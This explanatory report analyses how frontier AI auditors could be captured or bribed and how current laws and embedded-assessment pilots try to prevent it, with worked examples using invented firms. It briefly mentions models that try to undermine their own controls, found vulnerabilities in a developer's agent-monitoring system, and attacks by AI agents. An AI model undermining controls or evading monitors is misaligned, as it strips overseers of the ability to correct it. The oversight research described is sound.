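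Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit organisation modelled on the PCAOB. It could fine auditors, revoke their accreditation and have another auditor repeat their work. The government would approve its standards, but the organisation could pay more than the civil service to attract experts. To prevent capture, Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments might also have the power to appoint and remove board members.

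Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work further. One body would accredit auditors and review their work, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect fees and assign audits. Other organisations would write standards and settle disputes about access to information. The administrator would not see the auditors' findings, so it could not easily favour auditors who passed developers. Most of these bodies either do not exist yet or have no authority over AI audits. The fund administrator would be part of the accrediting body, so its independence would depend on rules that nobody has written.

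### One audit from fee to sanction

Larkfield's next audit might work as follows under the system Kalkar and colleagues propose (the amounts and events are invented). Larkfield pays $10m into the fund before the year begins. The administrator sets aside $6m for the audit and $2m for repeat tests. The other $2m pays for training, new methods, public reporting, and running the fund.

Three firms are accredited to test for biological misuse: Brook, Ashby and Tarn. Each submits a plan that lists its tests, the evidence it needs, its staff and its price. A committee judges the technical quality of the plans before comparing prices. It rejects Tarn's plan because it includes tests only in English. It then chooses Brook over Ashby because Ashby did the previous audit. Larkfield, the developer being audited, can object only to a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification. It points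 out that Brook's lead evaluator left a rival developer four months ago, and Brook replaces him.

The administrator pays Brook in three stages, for collecting data, handing over evidence and submitting the final report. Brook earns the same whether Larkfield passes or fails. In 1,000 planned attempts to obtain help with a biological weapon, the model gives 40 dangerous answers. A Larkfield manager tells Brook's new lead evaluator that a well-paid job will be open in the spring. She records the 40 answers as safe. Nobody there checks her work, and Brook issues a certificate.

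The regulator has secretly chosen this audit for a back-check. Its staff rerun 200 of Brook's prompts on a stored copy of the same model and get eight dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is about 4 percent, an honest evaluator would almost never get 1,000 safe answers in a row. The regulator asks a second team to repeat the test in case its own staff made a mistake, and the reserve pays for it.

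The second team gets similar results. The regulator suspends the certificate, and Larkfield has to delay its release until Ashby completes a new audit. Brook gets no more assignments while investigators search its records, where they find the message about the job. They conclude that Brook's managers did not know about the offer but should have had someone check the results. The regulator fines Brook $5m and withdraws its accreditation for biological misuse audits for three years. It also fines Larkfield for making the offer. If those audits brought in half of Brook's rent, Brook loses about $7.4m in total.

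Brook's loss would not have deterred its evaluator, who was planning to leave for Larkfield. If the new job was worth $500,000 more to her than staying, and the probability of detection was 0.16, the regulator would have needed to threaten her with a personal fine of about $3m. Back-checking every audit would have raised that probability to 0.62. If the regulator had done that and also made her wait two years before joining Larkfield, a fine of about $400,000 would have been enough.

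### Who could corrupt the regulator or the fund?

Having someone else assign the auditor does not reduce the value of a false certificate to Larkfield. In the earlier example, avoiding a three-month delay was worth about $90m, and Larkfield might offer some of that to a member of the assignment committee. Committee members have no accreditation rent to lose, and they may be part-time advisers who hope to work for a developer.

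A public draw would give committee members less influence to sell. The committee could decide which auditors were qualified, and a computer could choose among them at random. Larkfield might still persuade the committee to exclude a strict auditor, so the committee should have to publish its reasons for each exclusion and let auditors appeal. The draw would also make it harder to match an auditor's skills to a particular model.

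Auditors have their own reasons to influence the fund. Brook wants more assignments, and every accredited auditor gains by keeping out new ones. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude auditors and developers from governing the fund or voting on assignments. They would still let both give technical advice on what bidders must provide, but an adviser could suggest a neutral-sounding requirement that only one firm could meet.

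Their plan also lets the fund administrator choose which other accredited auditors sit on the panel that reviews disputed findings. An administrator who had sold the original assignment could therefore choose a friendly panel as well. It would be safer for another body to choose the panel, preferably at random.

The regulator might protect Brook even without a bribe, because revoking Brook's accreditation could expose the regulator's mistake in granting it. A government might also press the regulator to approve a domestic developer's model during an international race. If five developers paid equal fees into the fund, one developer's refusal to pay would cut the fund's income by a fifth. Kalkar and colleagues would require a financial reserve, independent yearly audits of the fund, and a publicly accountable body to approve its budget. These measures would make it harder for developers to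 deprive the fund of money, but they would not stop a government from doing so.

Separating these jobs helps most when the people doing them are independent. If an assigning official, an auditor and a back-checker each had a one in ten chance of giving in to pressure, and those chances were independent, all three would give in only one time in a thousand. In practice, the three might have worked at the same few companies. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that evaluators and developers' staff share social networks and ways of thinking about risk.

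Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. The channel should also accept complaints about the regulator and the fund, and reports should go to someone outside both. Otherwise, an auditor who learned that the fund's administrator was selling assignments would have to report it to the organisation that housed the fund and controlled the auditor's accreditation.

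## What do current laws and bills require of AI auditors?

In September 2026, California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI systems, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Its two new laws set rules for auditors but do not require developers to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028 but does not create a licence for auditors. The EU requires outside certification for a few kinds of AI system, and an international standard covers bodies that certify how companies manage AI.

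The table compares California's laws, the changes its officials proposed in November 2026, the EU's rules for "notified bodies" (officially designated certifiers), and the international standard ISO/IEC 42006.

| | AB 1405 (California) | SB 813 (California) | California's November proposals | EU notified bodies | ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted; binds auditors from 2029 | Enacted; criteria due in 2027 | Proposed | Rules for certifiers in force; developers' duties postponed | Published in 2025; voluntary |
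| Who recognises the auditor | State agency, by registration | State agency, by designation | State, by licence | National authority | National accreditation body |
| Who chooses it | Developer | Developer | Developer, or possibly the state | Usually the developer | Developer |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Developer, plus a surcharge | Developer | Developer |
| Independence rules | No interest likely to impair judgement; no auditing of own work | No pay tied to results; no dependence on the developer | A condition of the licence | No conflicting consulting; no ties to the developer or its rivals | No consulting on management systems |
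| Who gets the full report | Developer | Developer, as under AB 1405 | State regulators too | Developer; authority on request | Developer |
| Checks on past audits | Investigation after a complaint | None specified | None described | Authority monitors certifiers | Accreditor reviews files and watches audits |
| Grounds for revocation | Any violation, after a chance to put it right | Six, including conflicts of interest | Too little independence or expertise | Failure to meet requirements or duties | Failure to meet the standard |
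| Legal benefit to the developer | None stated | The audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit | None described | Permission to sell the system | None by itself |

### Registration under AB 1405

From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The law, as published in the bill database of the Californian news organisation CalMatters (*AB 1405*, 2026), requires little of applicants. Brook would pay an annual fee, list the state laws it audits against and any accreditations it holds, describe itself in up to 500 words, and file its standard operating procedure with trade secrets blacked out, but it would not sit a test. The agency would publish these details next to a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

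A covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs to comply with state law. California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of whether Larkfield follows its framework would probably be covered, but a test of whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon might not be. An earlier draft of the companion law, SB 813, used a broader definition, under which the auditor would have assessed whether the AI system itself met minimum safety or security requirements. California has therefore moved closer to the arrangement that failed in the PIP case, in which the audits covered procedures but not finished implants.

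The independence rules bar Brook from auditing Larkfield if Brook has a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Ordinary audit fees do not count as such an interest. A large consulting contract might count, but the agency would have to decide. The only explicit rule on consulting bars Brook from auditing anything it designed, built or operated for Larkfield. The law does not limit how much of Brook's income can come from one client, and it does not require auditor rotation.

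The bill's rules on jobs became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so Larkfield could offer Brook's lead evaluator a job the day after she signed her report. A former Larkfield employee must wait 12 months before auditing work for which they had material responsibility. None of these rules penalises the developer for making an offer.

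Brook's report must cover its results and the evidence for them, any deficiencies, and whether Larkfield has followed its internal safety protocols. It must also describe anything within the audit's scope that Brook did not assess and any material gaps in its access. Brook would probably have to disclose the log files it never opened, but the law requires Brook to give the report only to Larkfield, which already knows about them.

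CalMatters' text provides for an investigation when someone reports a violation, but not for routine inspections or back-checks. Larkfield would hardly complain about a lenient audit, and outsiders may never see the report. That leaves Brook's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report misconduct. If an insider comes forward in one case in twenty, as in the earlier example, Brook would refuse benefits only up to $0.9m even with a $2m yearly rent, because the law sets no fine of its own. Its real rent from registration would be much smaller, since any competitor can register too.

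A violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General. Before removing Brook, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable opportunity to contest the decision or "cure" the violation. This protects an honest auditor that forgot to update its details. It is less clear how an auditor would cure a false certificate, and a lenient agency might accept a promise of better procedures. The law also does not stop a removed firm's owners from registering a new firm.

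The law treats licensed accountants who comply with their profession's standards as meeting its requirements on reports and independence. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. An accounting firm could have far more to lose than Brook, because the board also controls the firm's licence for ordinary accounting work. Whether that risk deters the firm depends on how willing an accountancy board is to judge an AI audit.

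The duty to keep audit records for ten years is probably the most useful provision for failures that surface slowly. An investigator could use the records long afterwards to establish whether Brook ran the tests it reported. But the duty falls on the auditor, so nobody could rerun Brook's prompts on the original model unless Larkfield, the developer, had kept it.

### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 creates a voluntary tier above registration. The agency can designate auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. The enacted law leaves the agency to write most of the criteria (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Brook would submit its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and enough documentation for the agency to verify its claims.

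The agency must at least consider whether an applicant has competent staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and can reach conclusions free of the developer's control. An IVO may accept payment from the developer "at reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. An IVO therefore can't accept a bonus for passing Larkfield, but it could still be influenced by the prospect of next year's contract.

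A market rate is also a poor safeguard if most audits on the market are cheap, as they were in Gujarat. California's agency could ask for a minimum number of hours or evidence that the fee covers the planned tests.

The grounds for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation are more promising. Under its procedures, the agency must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest that impair independence, inadequate documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and any conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence" of the IVO. The agency could therefore act against Brook for missing records or a concealed relationship without proving that anyone took a bribe, or even that the certificate was false.

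Under SB 813, the agency would still need to detect any collusion between an independent verification organization (IVO) and a developer. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, changes in its governance and funding, and changes to its application. The report need not include what the IVO found at any developer. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security information, but it must keep the full text for five years. SB 813 does not require the agency to repeat an IVO's tests.

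Developers will also have a say in the criteria, because the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The competitors may stop one another from writing rules that suit a single company, but they share an interest in quick, undemanding audits.

The largest gap is that SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or selling AI in California. If few developers want an IVO, designation will bring Brook little extra profit, so the threat of losing designation will not deter Brook much.

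### What an audit is worth in court

An early version of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. The Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. If someone sued Larkfield over harm caused by its model, Larkfield could have escaped liability by proving that it held a valid certificate at the time, which is called an affirmative defence. A later draft reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that Larkfield had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could overcome with evidence.

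The enacted version contains neither. An audit performed to one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit. Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear but that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The wording does not require a favourable result, so a claimant might also cite a critical audit that Larkfield had ignored.

Weakening the legal benefit means fewer developers will volunteer for audits, which reduces the accreditation rent, but it also makes a false certificate less valuable. Suppose Larkfield estimates a 1 percent chance of losing a $10bn lawsuit, an expected cost of $100m. A certificate that worked as a complete defence would be worth up to $100m to it, slightly more than avoiding the three-month delay in the earlier example. If an audit used as evidence reduced the expected cost by a tenth, it would be worth $10m. A legislature that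 wanted to restore the stronger protection would need to deny it to any developer that had misled its auditor or helped to corrupt it.

### The September executive order

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. Nine days later, after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, he issued an executive order to speed up the laws' implementation. The agency must now publish its criteria and procedures for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the date in SB 813. Mondaq gives two dates for the registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The second fits better with Mondaq's statement that the order brought some deadlines forward by about a year. Either way, auditing without registration does not become unlawful until 2029.

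The order also told the agency to convene experts and recommend stronger laws by 16 November. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), the topics included requiring frontier developers to host an IVO on site for regular audits, and having IVOs verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already file. IVOs would also continually check that an emergency shutdown mechanism worked.

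CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, a bill that would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits. SB 53, the compromise that followed, emphasizes disclosure.

### The November recommendations

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the regulatory markets proposal. Her influence is easy to see in the report's recommendations. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set baseline standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into test procedures. The IVOs would assess developers continuously, with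 sufficient access to their models, and would give state regulators their unredacted findings.

Accounts of the report differ on who would have to comply. According to the official announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the baseline standards apply to all AI companies, which would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. The difference affects auditors as well as small companies, because a few hundred clients would support many more IVOs than five would.

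The report recommends licensing IVOs and revoking the licences of those that lack enough independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations, whereas the regulatory markets proposal let companies choose their own regulator. In October, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had told a state senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

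These changes would affect every part of the honesty condition except the fine. Compulsory audits would give an IVO's licence value, having the state assign auditors would remove the reward of repeat business, and sending the regulator unredacted findings would give it something to check. This last change is probably the most useful, but only if the regulator has staff who can read the findings critically. The changes would also increase what Larkfield would pay for a favourable finding if a developer could not release a model without one.

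State assignment is the least certain part, since the report recommends only that the state consider it. CalMatters describes the report's funding proposal as a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, rather than to a pooled fund. If Larkfield paid Brook $10m and the surcharge were 10 percent, Larkfield would owe another $1m, none of it for back-checks. The surcharge would also add more to the bill for a thorough audit than for a superficial one.

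Some recommendations would indirectly help expose false certificates. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, who may still know about a collusive bargain once it is safe to talk. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline would add little deterrence, because a two-week delay barely weakens a penalty. A wider definition of reportable incidents would help more. SB 53 covers only incidents that involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, as CalMatters explains, so many near misses that could contradict a certificate are never reported to the state.

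The state could also order a model shut down immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it. The emergency services office would then investigate and update its guidance. Its investigation could produce evidence about the model that neither the developer nor its auditor controlled.

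None of this is law. California's legislators could start proposing bills on 7 December 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January. In the statement CalMatters quotes, he mentions incident reporting and shutdown authority but not licences for auditors.

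### Illinois, Connecticut and Congress

Illinois's SB 315 will create the demand for auditors that California's laws lack. But the bill doesn't license auditors, so an Illinois auditor has no accreditation rent to lose, and the state has nothing to revoke after a false certificate. Lawsuits, other penalties and the loss of clients would have to deter collusion instead. The two states' approaches might partly complement each other if developers met the Illinois duty by hiring auditors that California had designated, but a developer looking for leniency would have no reason to do so.

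Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme for IVOs. The pilot could be valuable if the state repeated some of the IVOs' tests, since nobody yet knows how often two competent teams would disagree about a frontier model.

The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, provides for both audits and licensed IVOs. Summaries of the bill differ on which developers would need an audit and which would have to use a licensed IVO for it. The licensing requirement matters for collusion because a developer that may use any auditor can avoid the licensed ones.

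### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on the EU's existing system of notified bodies for products. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body when it certified PIP. A national authority assesses a certifier and notifies the European Commission, and the developer then normally chooses among the notified bodies. For some systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority does the assessment instead.

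Not all high-risk AI systems need a notified body. Developers of software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers assess their own systems. Developers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do the same if they fully apply official technical standards that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise, they need a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing procedure, which often involves a notified body.

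The rules for designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but most of these bodies' work on AI depends on duties that the EU has since postponed. The duties for listed uses such as hiring and biometrics now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

Notified bodies must follow the independence rules described earlier and carry liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability. The national authority can demand their documentation, including what the developer gave them, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw their designation. The Commission can also investigate if it doubts a notified body's competence, so a national authority that wanted to protect a domestic notified body would not have the final say.

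The Act also addresses the disruption that can deter authorities from revoking a notified body's designation. When an authority withdraws a designation, certificates that the body should not have issued become invalid. Others can remain valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. This would give Brook's honest clients time to find a replacement. The rule helps less if no other notified body has the right expertise.

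### Outside evaluators of general-purpose models

Larkfield's language model would fall under a different part of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, but does not need a certificate from a notified body. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

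A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own staff. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception addresses a real shortage of evaluators, but a developer could qualify for it more easily by offering them poor terms.

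The developer chooses these evaluators, and no official body accredits them, but a signatory must give the EU's AI Office any available reports by outside evaluators. California's enacted laws don't require that much. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. If it did this for a model that Brook had already tested, it would in effect be back-checking Brook.

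### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to handle AI. The auditor would check, for example, that Larkfield assesses risks, assigns someone to deal with them and reviews the results. A company can do all of this and still release a model whose safeguards fail.

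The standard builds on general rules for certifiers of management systems, which bar certifiers from consulting on those systems. Certification normally lasts three years, with at least one follow-up audit in each year between. The accreditation body reviews a certifier's files and sends assessors to watch some of its audits, a form of checking that AB 1405 and SB 813 lack. Watching an audit shows whether the certifier follows the method, but a certifier has a strong incentive to behave well while assessors are watching.

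These certificates may also be useful in California. SB 813 directs the agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable by accepting audits done for similar purposes, if they meet its own requirements. Mondaq lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks that might qualify, but adds that acceptance would not be automatic and that someone would have to identify the gaps. For a developer like Larkfield, the main gap would be the lack of any test of the model itself.

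## How independent are the auditors of frontier AI today?

No regulator yet accredits the organisations that test frontier models. They mostly work by invitation, so a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite them again. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditor laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

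### Who pays the assessors?

METR, a non-profit with fewer than 50 full-time staff, has worked with more of the leading developers than most assessors have. According to its web page *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for this work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (credit for using their models). Donors fund METR. CNBC (2026) reports that in August 2026 it announced about $71m in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6m in 2024.

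Refusing fees removes one way for a developer to reward leniency, but an unpaid assessor still values access. Suppose Brook were a charity with $10m a year in donations, and donors would withdraw a fifth of that if Larkfield denied it access. Larkfield could then threaten Brook with a loss of $2m a year, even though it paid Brook nothing. Brook might also lose donors if they caught it being lenient, which gives it a reason to be strict.

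METR can avoid this pressure by testing models after release without the developer's help, as it did with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But these tests come too late to stop a release and reveal little about what happens inside the company.

Another non-profit, AVERI, is led by Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing* and a former head of policy research at OpenAI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. In an unpaid pilot with Google DeepMind, AVERI used test prompts that Google could not see, so Google could not prepare its model for them.

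Taxpayers fund the government institutes in Britain and the United States, so the institutes do not need fees from developers, but they have generally relied on developers' cooperation to test a model before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists both institutes among its outside testers, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. OpenAI gave its outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release.

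Commercial firms have more obvious conflicts. Anthropic is paying for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, to work inside Anthropic and test its safeguards. Accenture and Anthropic have also been commercial partners since December 2025, when they announced a joint group to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. A harsh report from Faculty could therefore put that partnership at risk as well as Faculty's fee. In a statement quoted by CNBC, Anthropic said that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

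### The promise of embedded assessment

Outside evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model through the same kind of access that customers have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind July's attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound. A test of the final model cannot show whether a developer monitors the AI agents its own staff use.

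An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) identifies METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first such assessment at a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about.

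The second investigation took place at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on site. They could not query the model involved, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose work was often unreliable. METR says it accepted no payment from OpenAI for the investigation.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay can protect the public if the report describes a weakness that criminals could exploit,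 but it can also let a company announce the fix before anyone else learns of the problem.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on press reports of the terms.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls | Six people for four months; agreed models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | Its own conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the evidence |
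| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, to debug and align them | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Agreed case by case; narrower than METR proposed | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

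Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. If Goodfire helps correct a model during training and later assesses that model, it will be judging its own work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for such an assessment. Transluce, a non-profit, takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. Transluce can also take disputes to this committee.

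Apollo's terms are similar in some respects. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unflattering. Apollo can't easily enforce that promise, since it may not know what OpenAI has withheld. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

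### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

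OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and OpenAI has a process for giving them official statements about things they learn informally. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company should not have the final say over much of what outsiders investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

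By December, Nightingale's researchers had warned that the limits on Apollo's access might prevent it from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive report would still be useful if Apollo explained what missing evidence prevented a conclusion. But people who hear that Apollo spent four months inside OpenAI might assume that an inconclusive report means there was nothing to find.

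### What Charnock and colleagues recommend

Charnock and colleagues want assessments to cover at least how a developer monitors its internal agents, which permissions and security controls restrict those agents, and whether its models are aligned throughout their development. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer could refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it would have to share with the evaluators.

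The assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. A developer could redact sensitive details under a narrow rule, and evaluators would tell readers if a redaction affected their conclusions. A senior employee would be responsible for responding to the findings. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and to a government if that failed.

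Transluce's pilot with OpenAI meets some of these conditions. Transluce can escalate disputes, and it will publish which requests OpenAI granted or declined and how redactions affected its conclusions. But the pilot lasts only six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which excludes a large part of what embedded assessment was supposed to reveal. The Hugging Face attack, for example, involved internal models. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

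Charnock and colleagues cite on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production as precedents. These precedents support giving evaluators access more than they support using evaluators whom developers invite, because the US laws cited concern public inspectors whom a company cannot simply turn away.

### More access, closer ties

Embedding an assessor within a developer can make the assessor both better informed and more dependent. Suppose an outside tester finds a serious danger 30 percent of the time and always reports it, while an embedded team finds it 60 percent of the time. The public learns more from the outside tester if friendship, redactions or the hope of being invited back suppress more than half of the embedded team's findings.

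METR's three weeks at Anthropic suggest that evaluators can learn a lot by being embedded with a developer, but nobody has measured how much candour is lost. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding will make evaluation on developers' terms seem normal and leave the field open to capture. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking developers to admit several evaluation groups on equal terms and to rely on evaluators who have full editorial control. A second group could contradict a lenient first one, unless the developer chose both for their leniency.

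Close contact also makes it easier for a developer to offer an evaluator a job. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods mainly to stop evaluators from taking trade secrets to a rival. A developer should accept the same rule when it hires evaluators itself, since the ones it knows best will be those who have just assessed it.

### How much assurance do these assessments give?

Knowing how much access an auditor had is not enough to judge how far to trust its assessment. The table sets out the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

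| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The peak of current practice; recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risk across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
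| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

OpenAI's pilots give assessors access to more information than ordinary AAL-1 work does. They probably fall short of AAL-2, because each assessor sees a narrow part of the company and OpenAI decides what that part includes. In early 2026, METR carried out a broader assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and of how the companies used and monitored them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The companies could block the release of non-public evidence but had no editorial control.

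The levels measure the strength of an audit's evidence, so a well-informed auditor could reach a high level despite a conflict of interest. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The conflict disclosures in AEF-1 are meant to let readers see an evaluator's ties to the company and judge the findings accordingly. If Brook had disclosed a consulting contract with Larkfield, for example, a reader could discount a favourable report. But disclosure doesn't end the contract, and no regulator can penalise an evaluator that leaves something out.

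### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. In posts quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he says the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the dismissals were a warning to other employees that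 they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Its spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter and remained committed to outside evaluation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

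The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged misconduct, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. A developer is entitled to punish the theft of secrets, but it could also use a vague confidentiality rule to punish people for speaking candidly, and outsiders would see the same brief statement either way.

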